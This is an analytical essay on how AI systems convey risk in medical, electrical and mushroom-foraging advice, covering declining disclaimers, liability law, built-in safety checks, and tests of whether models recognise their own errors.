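Disclaimers became much rarer in AI models' medical answers between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released in those years 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, three times each. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

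The figure for 2022 comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and the mix of companies changes from year to year. Comparisons within one company are fairer, and they show the same fall. OpenAI's rate dropped from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers also report that the share of medical image interpretations with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second number is doubtful. By their own count, Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average over the four models from 2025 is about 10%.

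Disclaimers were rarest on some of the most dangerous questions, including those about medication, where a wrong dose can kill. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication.

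It is less clear that readers lost much. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor or warnings about particular hazards. They would have counted "I am an AI and not a doctor", but not a warning never to exceed eight tablets a day because more could destroy the liver. So the study can't show whether proper warnings also declined. The researchers used the models through the developer interface, so they would not have seen any notice a company displays around its chat box. The newest models they tested are now several generations old.

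Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The second part of that recommendation is much better than the first. When a reader sees a caution, the odds that the answer is dangerous change by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of dangerous answers with the caution / share of harmless answers with it).

Suppose one answer in 20 is dangerous, and a caution appears on 90% of the dangerous answers and 10% of the harmless ones. An answer with a caution then has about a 32% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for answers overall. If every answer has the caution, that chance stays at 5%, and the reader learns nothing from it about a particular answer.

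Some of the old disclaimers contained a little information of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its replies about mammograms overall, but to 52% of those about mammograms with the most suspicious features. From those figures, a disclaimer multiplied the odds that the mammogram belonged to the most suspicious group by about 1.8. But a patient would have had to see many replies to notice the pattern, and a sentence describing the suspicious area would have been far more useful.

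### The mushroom book and the law

Companies write cautions partly with courts in mind. An important American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), brought by two mushroom enthusiasts who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of their finds were safe. In 1988 they became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text, and they lost. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the strict rules for defective goods did not apply. The judges feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas. They also found that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy.

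The readers also argued that the publisher should have warned them either that the book was incomplete and they could not fully rely on it, or that nobody at the company had checked it. The judges rejected the first warning because the publisher could not know which warnings the book needed without analysing its contents in detail, a duty they had just refused to impose. They thought the second unnecessary because the publisher had never guaranteed the text. The court, too, had noticed that a proper warning takes more work than a disclaimer.

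An AI company could not comfortably rely on this decision. Putnam sold a text that other people had written, while an AI company's own model composes the reply. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, compared them to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar. An app that names a mushroom from a photograph seems closer to the compass, and a chatbot that explains how to tell mushrooms apart closer to the book. But the court's remark about software was an aside, made in 1991 without chatbots in mind.

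European law is about to become stricter. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for deaths and injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Free software is covered too if a company supplies it in the course of business. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that day (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). An older chatbot can come under the new rules once an update substantially modifies it.

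Several countries will miss the deadline. In September, Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Members of the European Parliament are also divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

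The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so it doesn't cover the contents of an e-book about mushrooms. It may or may not cover a chatbot's reply. An injured forager could argue that the reply is what the software produces when it runs, and that the EU expects companies to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. The company could answer that he was harmed by believing a sentence, as the readers of the encyclopedia were. The forager's argument seems stronger to me when an app's only purpose is identification, but no court has yet had the chance to apply the new rules.

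The directive is much clearer about warnings, which "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including when they aren't concentrating. A good warning may still help the company, because courts take a product's presentation into account and can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. A forager who ignored "this could be a death cap, do not eat it" would have a weaker claim than one who ignored "AI can make mistakes".

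### Whom a disclaimer protects

Most people never open terms of use, so a warning placed there is unlikely to reach a customer who is about to start a repair. The Bunnings assistant once gave a customer in Queensland six steps for replacing a plug. Its terms list do-it-yourself information as one of the assistant's purposes, but also state that this guidance "does not constitute advice" and that customers rely on the assistant at their "sole risk". They sensibly ask people to consult professionals, consider their own skills and wear protective equipment.

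Such terms protect the company only as far as the law allows. Bunnings acknowledges that guarantees under Australian consumer law still apply. Under the new directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The words "at your sole risk" would therefore not defeat a claim that the directive covers, though they may still discourage people from making one.

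Another of Bunnings' terms is that it deletes conversation logs after a base period of 30 days. This could matter more to an injured customer, because a badly wired plug can work for months before it hurts anyone. In the European Union, claimants with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence from the company, but a retailer there with the same policy might already have deleted the conversation.

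Public Citizen defends frequent reminders that AI makes mistakes, arguing that people trust machines too much. A new user may well become more careful after reading one. The group also wants companies to test high-risk tools before release and publish the error rates, and it would forbid them to use fine print to avoid liability. Those measures would help a forager more than another reminder would. He could use a published rate of deadly errors to judge how much to distrust the tool, and a company that had to pay for those errors would have a reason to reduce them.

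## Building checks into the instructions

Someone can read a warning, believe it, and still not notice that the hazard is already there. A householder who reads "make sure the power is off" may switch off the wrong circuit and believe he has followed the instruction. On the fourth view, the system should write instructions that expose such an error before it does harm. In this case, they would tell the householder to put a tester on the wire and stop unless it shows that the wire is dead. This approach is modelled on medication safety and electrical work, where people assume that even competent workers will sometimes make mistakes.

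If an error occurs with probability *p*, and a check misses it a share *m* of the time, the chance that it gets through is

*p* × *m*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one householder in 20 switches off the wrong circuit and the test misses the live wire one time in 50. A live wire then goes undetected in one job in 1,000, compared with 50 in 1,000 if nobody tests. This calculation doesn't depend on the system's confidence. A good check can expose a mistake that the system did not anticipate, including one in its own answer.

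### Doses that are hard to misread

"Take 2 tablets" is right for only one strength of tablet. A safer instruction gives the amount of drug first, then the number and strength of the tablets, as in "1,000 mg, which is 2 tablets of 500 mg". Someone with tablets of a different strength can then notice the mismatch. The man in Hangzhou who took eight triple-strength antiviral pills had no stated strength to compare with the one on his box.

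The way a dose is written can also cause an overdose. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists notations that people have misread, leading to harmful or potentially harmful errors.

| Risky notation | Possible misreading | Safer notation |
|---|---|---|
| .5 mg | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| 1.0 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg |
| 10mg | 100 mg or 1,000 mg, if the "m" looks like zeros | 10 mg |
| propranolol20 mg | propranolol 120 mg | propranolol 20 mg |
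| 1/2 tablet | 1 or 2 tablets | half tablet |
| 1 tsp | 1 tablespoon | the amount in mL |
| 50 µg | 50 mg | 50 mcg |

Most of these misreadings multiply the dose by ten or more. ISMP marks the notations that cause trouble mainly in handwriting. None of those in the table has that mark, so they can still be misread when a chatbot types them. The list is for health professionals, but a patient reading a phone at night seems at least as likely to miss a decimal point. ISMP recommends commas in large numbers only in the United States, because some other countries use the comma as a decimal point, and a German reader could take the "1,000 mg" above to mean one milligram.

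An instruction also needs a daily maximum. "Take 2 tablets every 4 hours" allows 12 tablets in 24 hours, which for 500-milligram paracetamol is 6 grams, 2 grams over the adult limit. The maximum should cover every product that contains the drug, so the system has to call the ingredient by a name the reader can find on other boxes. ISMP warns that people don't recognise the abbreviation APAP as acetaminophen, and a British visitor to the United States may not know that acetaminophen is paracetamol.

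### Parents with cups and syringes

With liquid medicines, the person also has to measure the dose. In 2016 Yin, Parker and colleagues published a randomised experiment in which each parent measured nine doses, using a cup and two types of oral syringe. The experiment compared five pairings of the units on the label and the measuring tool. About 84% of parents made at least one error, and 21% measured more than double the dose at least once, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools*, a summary on a US government site.

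Citeline's *Liquid Dosing Accuracy Four-Times Better With Oral Syringes* reports that parents got the dose wrong in 43% of attempts with a cup and 16.7% with a syringe marked every 0.2 mL. The "four times" in the headline refers to the odds of an error, while the error rate was about 2.6 times as high with the cup. Switching to the syringe still reduced errors more than most rewording could.

The units on the label and tool mattered less. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that errors varied little among the five label and tool pairings, although parents made more errors when the label used only teaspoons and the tool was marked in both units than when the label and tool both used only millilitres. Parents also tended to improve over the nine attempts, so a system could suggest a practice run with water.

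Kitchen spoons and even purpose-made tools can give the wrong dose when used correctly. *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka* found substantial inaccuracies in household spoons, measuring cups and commercially produced graduated spoons. An instruction to give 5 mL should therefore also specify an oral syringe from the pharmacy.

An older comparison shows how much a built-in check can reduce dosing errors. Of carers who received a prescription and spoken instructions, 37% gave the correct dose, according to the systematic review *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting*. With a syringe and a demonstration as well, 83% did. With a line on the syringe at the correct dose, all of them did. The same study found that 60% of carers who used syringes at home used them incorrectly, so the line probably helped more than the syringe. It let carers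 match a level instead of reading numbers. A chatbot can tell a parent to ask the pharmacist to mark the syringe this way.

### Proving a wire dead

Electricians call their version of this safe isolation. It is a fixed sequence, and each step exposes or prevents a different error.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test the tester on a source known to be live | A flat battery or broken lead, which would make every wire look dead |
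| Switch off the supply | Working on a live circuit |
| Lock the switch and keep the key | Somebody else turning the power back on |
| Test every conductor in the circuit | The wrong switch, a wrong label, or a second supply |
| Test the tester again | A tester that failed after the first check |

The lock matters at home too, because a relative may find the fridge off and reset the circuit-breaker. HSE advises locking each isolation device, having the person doing the work keep all the keys, and posting a warning notice. The padlock is a guard in the hierarchy of controls, but the tests still rely on the person doing them correctly.

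Testing the circuit catches the widest range of mistakes. SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 14*, from a firm that accredits contractors, warns against assuming that equipment is dead because a switch is off, and tells workers to test the neutral as well as the live conductors. Power and Cables' *Proving Dead To Keep You Safe*, from an equipment supplier, explains that a neutral can become live through a load on another circuit, even when its own circuit is locked off. A writer in the trade magazine Reliable Plant describes testing a circuit that he "knew" was dead and seeing the detector light up. Someone had installed a second supply years earlier, and nobody working there remembered it.

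The tester must be tested both before and after checking the wire, because it shows nothing whether the wire is dead or the tester is broken. If one circuit in 50 that people believe is off is really live, and one tester in 100 is broken, then a live wire will appear dead in one job in 5,000. If the tester fails its second check, the wire's reading can't be trusted and the person has to start again.

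Authorities differ on how and when to check a voltage tester. SELECT (2022), the Scottish electrical contractors' association, tells electricians to check it on a proving unit, a small device that supplies a safe test voltage, and to use a known live source only as a last resort. Using a live source means the person has to put probes on it. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-307-37815* requires checking the tester before and after the test only for circuits above 600 volts. British mains is well below that limit and still kills people, so a chatbot should follow the stricter British practice.

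Replacing a plug needs a simpler check: the person can pull the plug out of the socket and hold it. But that protects only the person doing the work. The fatal error in the café accident was a misplaced wire, which testing for a dead circuit would not have revealed. The hold point therefore has to come before the plug goes back into the socket. For a modern British plug, the person should confirm that the brown wire goes to the live terminal, the blue to neutral and the green-and-yellow to earth, and leave the appliance unplugged if any wire doesn't match.

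### Mushroom checks that can only exclude

Foragers check for a death cap by digging up the whole stem and looking for a sac at the base. They then look at the gills, which stay white in a death cap but turn pink and then brown in a field mushroom. A death cap's spore print is white, while a field mushroom's is dark brown. Making a print can take up to 24 hours, according to Brandecker and colleagues.

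A sac, white gills or a white print is enough reason to throw the mushroom away. Some edible species have these features too, so the forager will sometimes discard a mushroom that was safe to eat, but that mistake is harmless. The absence of these features doesn't show that a mushroom is safe, because the checks exclude only the species they are meant for. A mushroom with no sac and a brown print is probably not a death cap, but it could be a deadly galerina, which has no sac and leaves a rusty-brown print.

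These checks can also miss a warning sign that is there, as the broken tester does. If the forager cuts the stem at ground level, the sac stays in the soil and the mushroom seems not to have one. A white spore print on white paper looks like no print.

Take the pale mushroom with a 6% chance of being a death cap, and suppose a beginner misses the sac one time in ten. If every harmless candidate passes, the chance of a death cap after the mushroom has passed is

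(0.06 × 0.1) / (0.06 × 0.1 + 0.94) = 0.6%,

or about 1 in 160. That is much better than 6%, but some 60 times the forager's limit of 1 in 10,000. Three such checks would bring the chance down to about 1 in 16,000 if their errors were independent, which is within his limit. They probably aren't independent. The same beginner performs all three on the same specimen, and an old or damaged mushroom can spoil more than one of them. Any other deadly species that passes all three adds a risk that repeating them cannot reduce.

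Some people can't do the checks. At least four patients in the Californian outbreak ate mushrooms that someone else had picked, including a woman who found hers in a bag on top of a rubbish bin. If the picker left the base of the stem in the ground, the person eating the mushroom can't inspect it. A system should therefore write "find the whole base, with soil still on it, and throw the mushroom away if you can't" instead of "check that there is no sac", so that a reader who can't find the base knows not to eat the mushroom. Even when a mushroom passes every check, the system should send the reader to an expert and never say the mushroom is safe to eat.

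### Why the system should ask first

A system can check its assumptions about the person by asking questions. In a large experiment at Oxford, models did well when given all the facts but badly when ordinary people had to supply them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten medical scenarios, covering conditions such as gallstones and anaemia. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results.

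| | Condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told NPR in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model told them to go to an emergency department. Another described the same life-threatening scenario without those words, and the model suggested taking aspirin and staying at home.

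The second column matters more for safety than the drop from 94.9%, which gets most of the attention. Even when given every fact, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so better questions could have raised the share of right actions by only about 12 percentage points. The participants were also acting out a written case, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse. All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, as OpenAI has pointed out about its own.

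Newer models still tend to answer too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models on 28 July 2026 with four scripted cases, each beginning with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included home-care advice. When the models were also told to ask first about whatever would most change the urgency, this fell to 0 of 12.

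The instruction was less successful at getting the models to ask the right question. In one case, the patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. The test had only four cases and no real patients, but it suggests that developers need to specify the decisive questions for each hazard.

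For vomiting, one of those questions is whether the person has eaten wild mushrooms. Hua and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply from July 2026 to the same opening message. The reply advised sips of water and bland food, noted that food poisoning often improves within 24 to 48 hours, and didn't ask what the person had eaten until the last line. The false recovery in death cap poisoning can happen in the same period. Brandecker and colleagues warn that doctors can also miss the poisoning if nobody finds out that the patient ate mushrooms.

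The length of a reply and the position of its questions affect whether people answer those questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports several small studies at Google with people who had real health questions. When a prototype asked questions for several turns before giving an answer, all ten participants replied to them, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. Nine also replied to at least one question from the version that answered immediately. When another prototype put its questions inside or after long answers, only one participant in ten replied directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. A question that follows the dose in a reply is not a hold point, because the person can take the tablets without answering it.

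Asking questions first need not drive people away. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots used by 802 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One was a plain chatbot, and the other gathered context and then worked through a fixed sequence. About 42% of conversations ended early in both groups. Clinicians who didn't know which chatbot they were reading judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of structured conversations and 50.6% of plain ones. The structured chatbot did more than ask questions, so these gains may have other causes. People preparing for an appointment are also probably more patient than someone with a headache at midnight.

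Questions cause delay, so a system should ask one only if a plausible answer would change the instruction. If someone has already swallowed a possibly poisonous mushroom, the system should first tell them to call a poison centre, then ask its questions.

### Rewriting "take 8 tablets"

Suppose the usual dose of an antiviral drug is 800 mg once a day. Most pharmacies sell it in 100 mg tablets, so a chatbot replies, "Take 8 tablets." A man with imported 300 mg tablets would take 2,400 mg.

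A safer reply starts with questions and no dose:

> Please don't take any tablets yet. Look at the box and tell me the name of the drug and the strength of each tablet in mg. Have you ever had kidney or liver problems? What other medicines have you taken since this time yesterday, including cold remedies?

Most of these questions come from factors that a kidney specialist listed in The Standard's report on the Hangzhou case. For a child, the system would also need the weight. If the man answers "300 mg", the system divides 800 by 300 and gets 2.67 tablets. It should not round this to 3. A dose that isn't a whole number of tablets is a sign that the dose and the tablets don't match, and the system should send him to a pharmacist.

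If he answers "100 mg" and nothing else raises a concern, the instruction could read:

> Take 800 mg by mouth, once a day. With 100 mg tablets, that is 8 tablets. STOP before you swallow them and read the strength on the box again. If it is not 100 mg, take none and call a pharmacist. Then find the maximum dose in the leaflet. If it is lower than 800 mg, take none and call a pharmacist. Do not take more than 800 mg in 24 hours, counting every product that contains this drug. If you feel unusually tired or sick, or pass less urine than normal, stop taking the tablets and get medical help the same day. Do not assume that you have a cold.

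The second look at the box is meant to catch a mistake by the man who answered from memory, and the leaflet is meant to catch an error by the system. If the chatbot had written 8,000 mg, a question about the box would not have exposed the error, but the leaflet would have, because its figure didn't come from the chatbot. The stop condition covers errors that both checks miss, and its last sentence is for anyone who would make the same mistake as the man in Hangzhou.

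The new version is much longer than three words, and some readers will skim it. The system can keep each message short by sending one part at a time.

### Skipped and botched checks

People who are tired or in a hurry skip steps, especially steps that have never made a difference before. If a share *s* of people skip the check, the chance that an error gets through becomes

*p* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*).

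Suppose 30% of householders skip the circuit test. With the earlier figures, the householder then reaches a live wire in about 16 of 1,000 jobs, instead of one. A perfect tester would lower this only to 15. Halving the number of people who skip the test would lower it to about 8. The designer should therefore worry more about skipping than about the quality of the test.

Unlike a printed manual, a chatbot can withhold the next step until the person reports a result. It should ask "What strength does the box give?" rather than "Have you checked the box?", because people can answer yes to the second without looking at it. People also have to notice the question, and the Google studies suggest keeping the reply short and always putting the question in the same place. A determined person can still make up a result or find the remaining steps elsewhere.

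Novices may also do the check badly. Parents with a good syringe still got about one dose in six wrong. Electrical testing may be worse, because many householders own the wrong instrument. STFC, a British public research body, forbids its staff to confirm that a low-voltage circuit is dead with a multifunction instrument (such as a multimeter), a single-contact neon indicator (a neon screwdriver) or a non-contact indicator (a detector pen). It also wants indicators for mains circuits to respond down to 50 volts, roughly the level at which HSE considers contact dangerous.

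Defenders of checks can answer that designers should choose checks a beginner can do, and write them so that a failed attempt leads to stopping. A beginner can use the line on a syringe, and "throw it away if you can't find the base" tells the reader to stop if the check fails. Where no such check exists, as for fixed wiring without a proper voltage indicator, the instructions should say to call an electrician. An independent safeguard also helps. HSE recommends residual current devices rated at no more than 30 milliamps, which can save the life of someone who has done everything else wrong, although they don't protect against every type of shock.

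### Encouraging people who should not start

A clear procedure with a professional tone may persuade people to rewire a light when they would otherwise have paid an electrician. In the example above, the test reduces live-wire contacts from 50 to about 16 per 1,000 jobs, even if 30% of people skip it. But if the instructions make the job look manageable enough that more than about three times as many people attempt it, the total number of contacts rises. The threshold is probably lower, because the newcomers are likely to be less skilled than the people who would have tried anyway.

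This objection is weak for medicines, because a patient with a prescription will take the tablets whether or not the instructions are good. It is strong for fixed wiring and close to decisive for mushrooms. A beginner who has dug up a mushroom's base, inspected the gills and waited overnight for a spore print will find it harder to throw the mushroom away after so much work.

The first hold point should come before the job begins. For a light fitting, the system can ask whether the person is legally allowed to do the work where they live, whether they own a two-pole voltage indicator and a way to test it, and whether they can lock the circuit off. The customer in Queensland who asked how to replace a plug would have failed the legal check, and most householders would fail the voltage indicator check before they had unscrewed anything.

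## Can AI systems tell when they are wrong?

A householder without a voltage indicator fails the first check even if the AI system is certain he should go ahead. Stated confidence and abstention, however, depend on the system's own doubt, so they protect someone only if the system is less certain on questions where a wrong answer could kill.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a system can tell when it is dangerously wrong, because calibration gives confusing two edible species the same weight as mistaking a death cap for a field mushroom. A useful test has to count the dangerous mistakes separately and check how sure the system was when it made them.

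### Identification apps

In 2026 the journal *npj Science of Food* published a test of 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to the Sentinel-Times, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten, and one tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

The newspaper doesn't name the tools or give the number of toxic mushrooms they called edible. The test used about two photographs of each species, too few to show how often a tool misses the death cap. The best tool's overall score of about 86% could easily be seven points too high or too low.

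Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, or someone had already cleaned the mushroom for cooking. An app that could tell when it was wrong would be less confident about such photographs. These tools may be less confident internally, since they rank species by probability, but the Sentinel-Times reports that users see only a single name, with no indication of uncertainty.

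Some apps change what they show when their confidence is low. Flora Incognita, which identifies plants, gives no name if its best suggestion scores below 0.2, and more than one name if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. Those limits come from *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, a Canadian test of plant apps. They are reasonable for someone surveying a meadow but would be dangerous for a forager. If an app with the same limits gave a pale mushroom an 80% chance of being a field mushroom and a 6% chance of being a death cap, it would presumably show only "field mushroom", because the top score is above 0.7.

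*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, published in 2023, tested three apps on 78 specimens that a poison centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia, received in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the app, they correctly identified 30% to 44% of the poisonous mushrooms and 27% to 67% of the death caps. The apps have probably changed a lot since then.

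Snake identification apps have done no better. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a review of snakebite tools, describes an app that identified 2 of 24 photographed snakes correctly and called 10 of them nonvenomous. Another returned no result for any of the 24, which avoided dangerous errors but gave users no help. One app in the review gave an accuracy of more than 100% for each identification, which is impossible, so its developer can't have checked the figure.

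Wrongly calling a snake nonvenomous or a mushroom edible can do harm even after the bite or the meal. Dimitrova and colleagues warn that false reassurance from mushroom apps may lead people to put off getting medical help.

### Where the lethal mistakes are

In September 2026 Quesma published tests of general AI models, the kind behind popular chatbots, on 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous species. The photographs came from a Danish citizen-science project in which experts verify the names, sometimes with DNA. For each photograph, a model had to return the five most likely Latin names and nothing else, so it could not express doubt or add a warning. Quesma is a company, but it published its code, its list of photographs and every answer, so others can repeat the test.

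In a second article, Quesma reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with a correct first guess 65% of the time. Its five guesses included the correct species 85% of the time, so even the best model missed it in 15% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second, with 54% for the first guess and 73% for all five.

Most of the mistakes were harmless, but the rate of dangerous ones was only weakly related to how hard a species was to identify. The table gives results across the models for one edible species and five deadly ones.

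| Species in the photograph | Named correctly | Mistaken for an edible species | A common wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | Brown birch bolete |
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |

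The models were much worse at naming the hornbeam bolete than the death cap, but the hornbeam bolete is good to eat, so eating it under the wrong name is harmless. They mistook the poisonous fool's funnel for an edible species about half the time. Foragers have long confused the funeral bell, also called the deadly galerina, with the edible sheathed woodtuft. heise online's *Pilze sammeln mit KI* (2026) also warned in September that apps and AI tools sometimes give deadly advice about that pair.

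The models differed widely in how often they called poisonous mushrooms edible. Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, the leaders in the first round, did so about 12% of the time. Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, did so more than a third of the time. Muse Spark 1.2 made few such mistakes, but Quesma thinks it only "looks safe" because it so often declined to guess. That seems harsh, since a model that declines is safer for a forager, provided he doesn't then ask a worse model.

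Quesma also tried telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark, and it didn't help. This slightly weakens the case for having systems ask people about their situation, because a question is useful only if the model uses the answer well.

### The same photographs with room for doubt

Quesma then showed each of nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked, "What mushroom is that?" This produced 3,240 open-ended replies.

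Most models named the right species about as often as before. Quesma reports three exceptions: Claude Opus 5 fell from 36% to 28%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 25% to 17%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54% to 32%. Astra's fall is probably exaggerated, because its 54% is its score on all 1,040 photographs, while the Claude models' starting figures seem to cover only the poisonous species. On the full set, Opus scored 44% and Sonnet 32%.

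Warnings made a much bigger difference. Only one of 3,240 replies misidentified a poisonous mushroom without giving any warning. In that reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash called a deadly brown roll-rim a shiitake and added that the cracks in its cap were "highly prized in Asian culinary traditions". Quesma counts four other serious errors, all of which included some caution. Two involved the yellow knight, which is on both Poland's official list of mushrooms that may be sold and Wikipedia's list of deadly species, so a photograph can't settle whether it is safe to eat.

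Quesma published eight replies about the brown roll-rim. Five named the shiitake, and three named other edible species. A cautious forager who asked several chatbots would probably have been told "shiitake" more than once and become more confident. Nearly all of the replies mentioned the cracked cap, which may have misled them in the same way. In 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), Qian Yaguan, a professor of AI in Zhejiang, says that AI vision depends heavily on texture and much less on shape.

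The replies about a photographed death cap are more worrying. All nine told the user not to eat it, but only two mentioned the death cap. The other seven called it a brittlegill, a group with many edible species, and two of those seven named an upset stomach as the danger. Four of the nine replies mentioned tasting a tiny piece, which helps to tell one brittlegill from another. If a beginner tasted a death cap this way, a mild taste would point them towards an edible species. The models that chose a brittlegill were unsure which one it was, when they should have doubted that it was a brittlegill at all. The system that offered the man in Nara a choice of two edible mushrooms made a similar mistake. Quesma picked these examples, so they don't show how common such replies are.

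The test also makes the warnings look more impressive than they are, because it used only poisonous mushrooms. A model that ended every reply about mushrooms with "don't eat this" would pass easily, even if it could not tell when it was wrong. The fact-checkers quoted by 千龙网 found something similar on a tiny scale when they gave one mushroom photograph to several AI tools. The answers differed, but all of them included safety advice.

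### Do the models ask for more when they are wrong?

Quesma came closer to measuring doubt by counting how often each model asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or the habitat. It counted these requests separately for right and wrong guesses. The two rates are enough to calculate the AUROC, which here measures how well a request for evidence separates wrong guesses from right ones, with ties counted as half.

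| Model | Right species | Asked when right | Asked when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% | 56% |
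| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% | 53% |

Every model asked more often when its guess was wrong, so asking is at least some evidence of error. Quesma considers GPT-6 Astra "wiser" than Gemini because Astra always asked when its guess was wrong. But Astra also asked in 88% of the cases where it was right, so a request from it is almost no evidence of a mistake. It behaves as if it follows a general rule to be cautious about mushrooms. That is a good rule for mushrooms, but a model that was equally cautious about paracetamol would ask so often that people would learn to ignore its questions.

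Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate of the nine but the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A forager needs a system that is good at both. If the rates in the table all cover the 360 poisonous photographs, about 14% of the replies in which Gemini asked for nothing more were wrong, compared with about 22% for Sonnet, because Sonnet made many more mistakes overall. Some of these mistakes only confused one poisonous species with another.

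OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced Astra and all three Claude models with newer versions, which may behave differently. Quesma also didn't fulfill model requests for extra evidence, so the test doesn't show whether that evidence would have improved the answers.

### Doses and wiring

There seems to be no public test that grades AI wiring instructions and also records how sure the system was. The closest test covers everyday hazards in general. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested 18 models on a set of 2,013 pictures with accompanying text, drawn from ten areas of daily life, in which the danger can't be inferred from the text alone. In an invented example, someone asks where to plug in a heater and sends a photo of a socket beside a full bath. The set also included harmless cases, to catch models that are too cautious.

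The best models responded safely to only 57.2% of the unsafe queries. They date from January 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Still, this kind of failure makes stated confidence especially unreliable, because if a model overlooks the bath, its answer will sound as confident as it would about any other socket.

A wiring test would be easy to build. The three wires in a British plug can be connected to its three terminals in six ways, only one of which is correct. Two of the wrong arrangements connect the green-and-yellow wire to the live terminal, which would put an appliance's metal casing at mains voltage. Researchers could photograph all six arrangements in a variety of plugs, ask models whether each is safe, and count how often they approve the two that make the casing live.

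Tests of medical advice tend to score a model's answers without measuring its confidence. The Oxford experiment, for example, didn't measure whether models were less confident when they chose the wrong course of action. Older models don't seem to have given more warnings when the risk was higher, since disclaimers were much rarer in their answers about medication safety than in those about symptoms.

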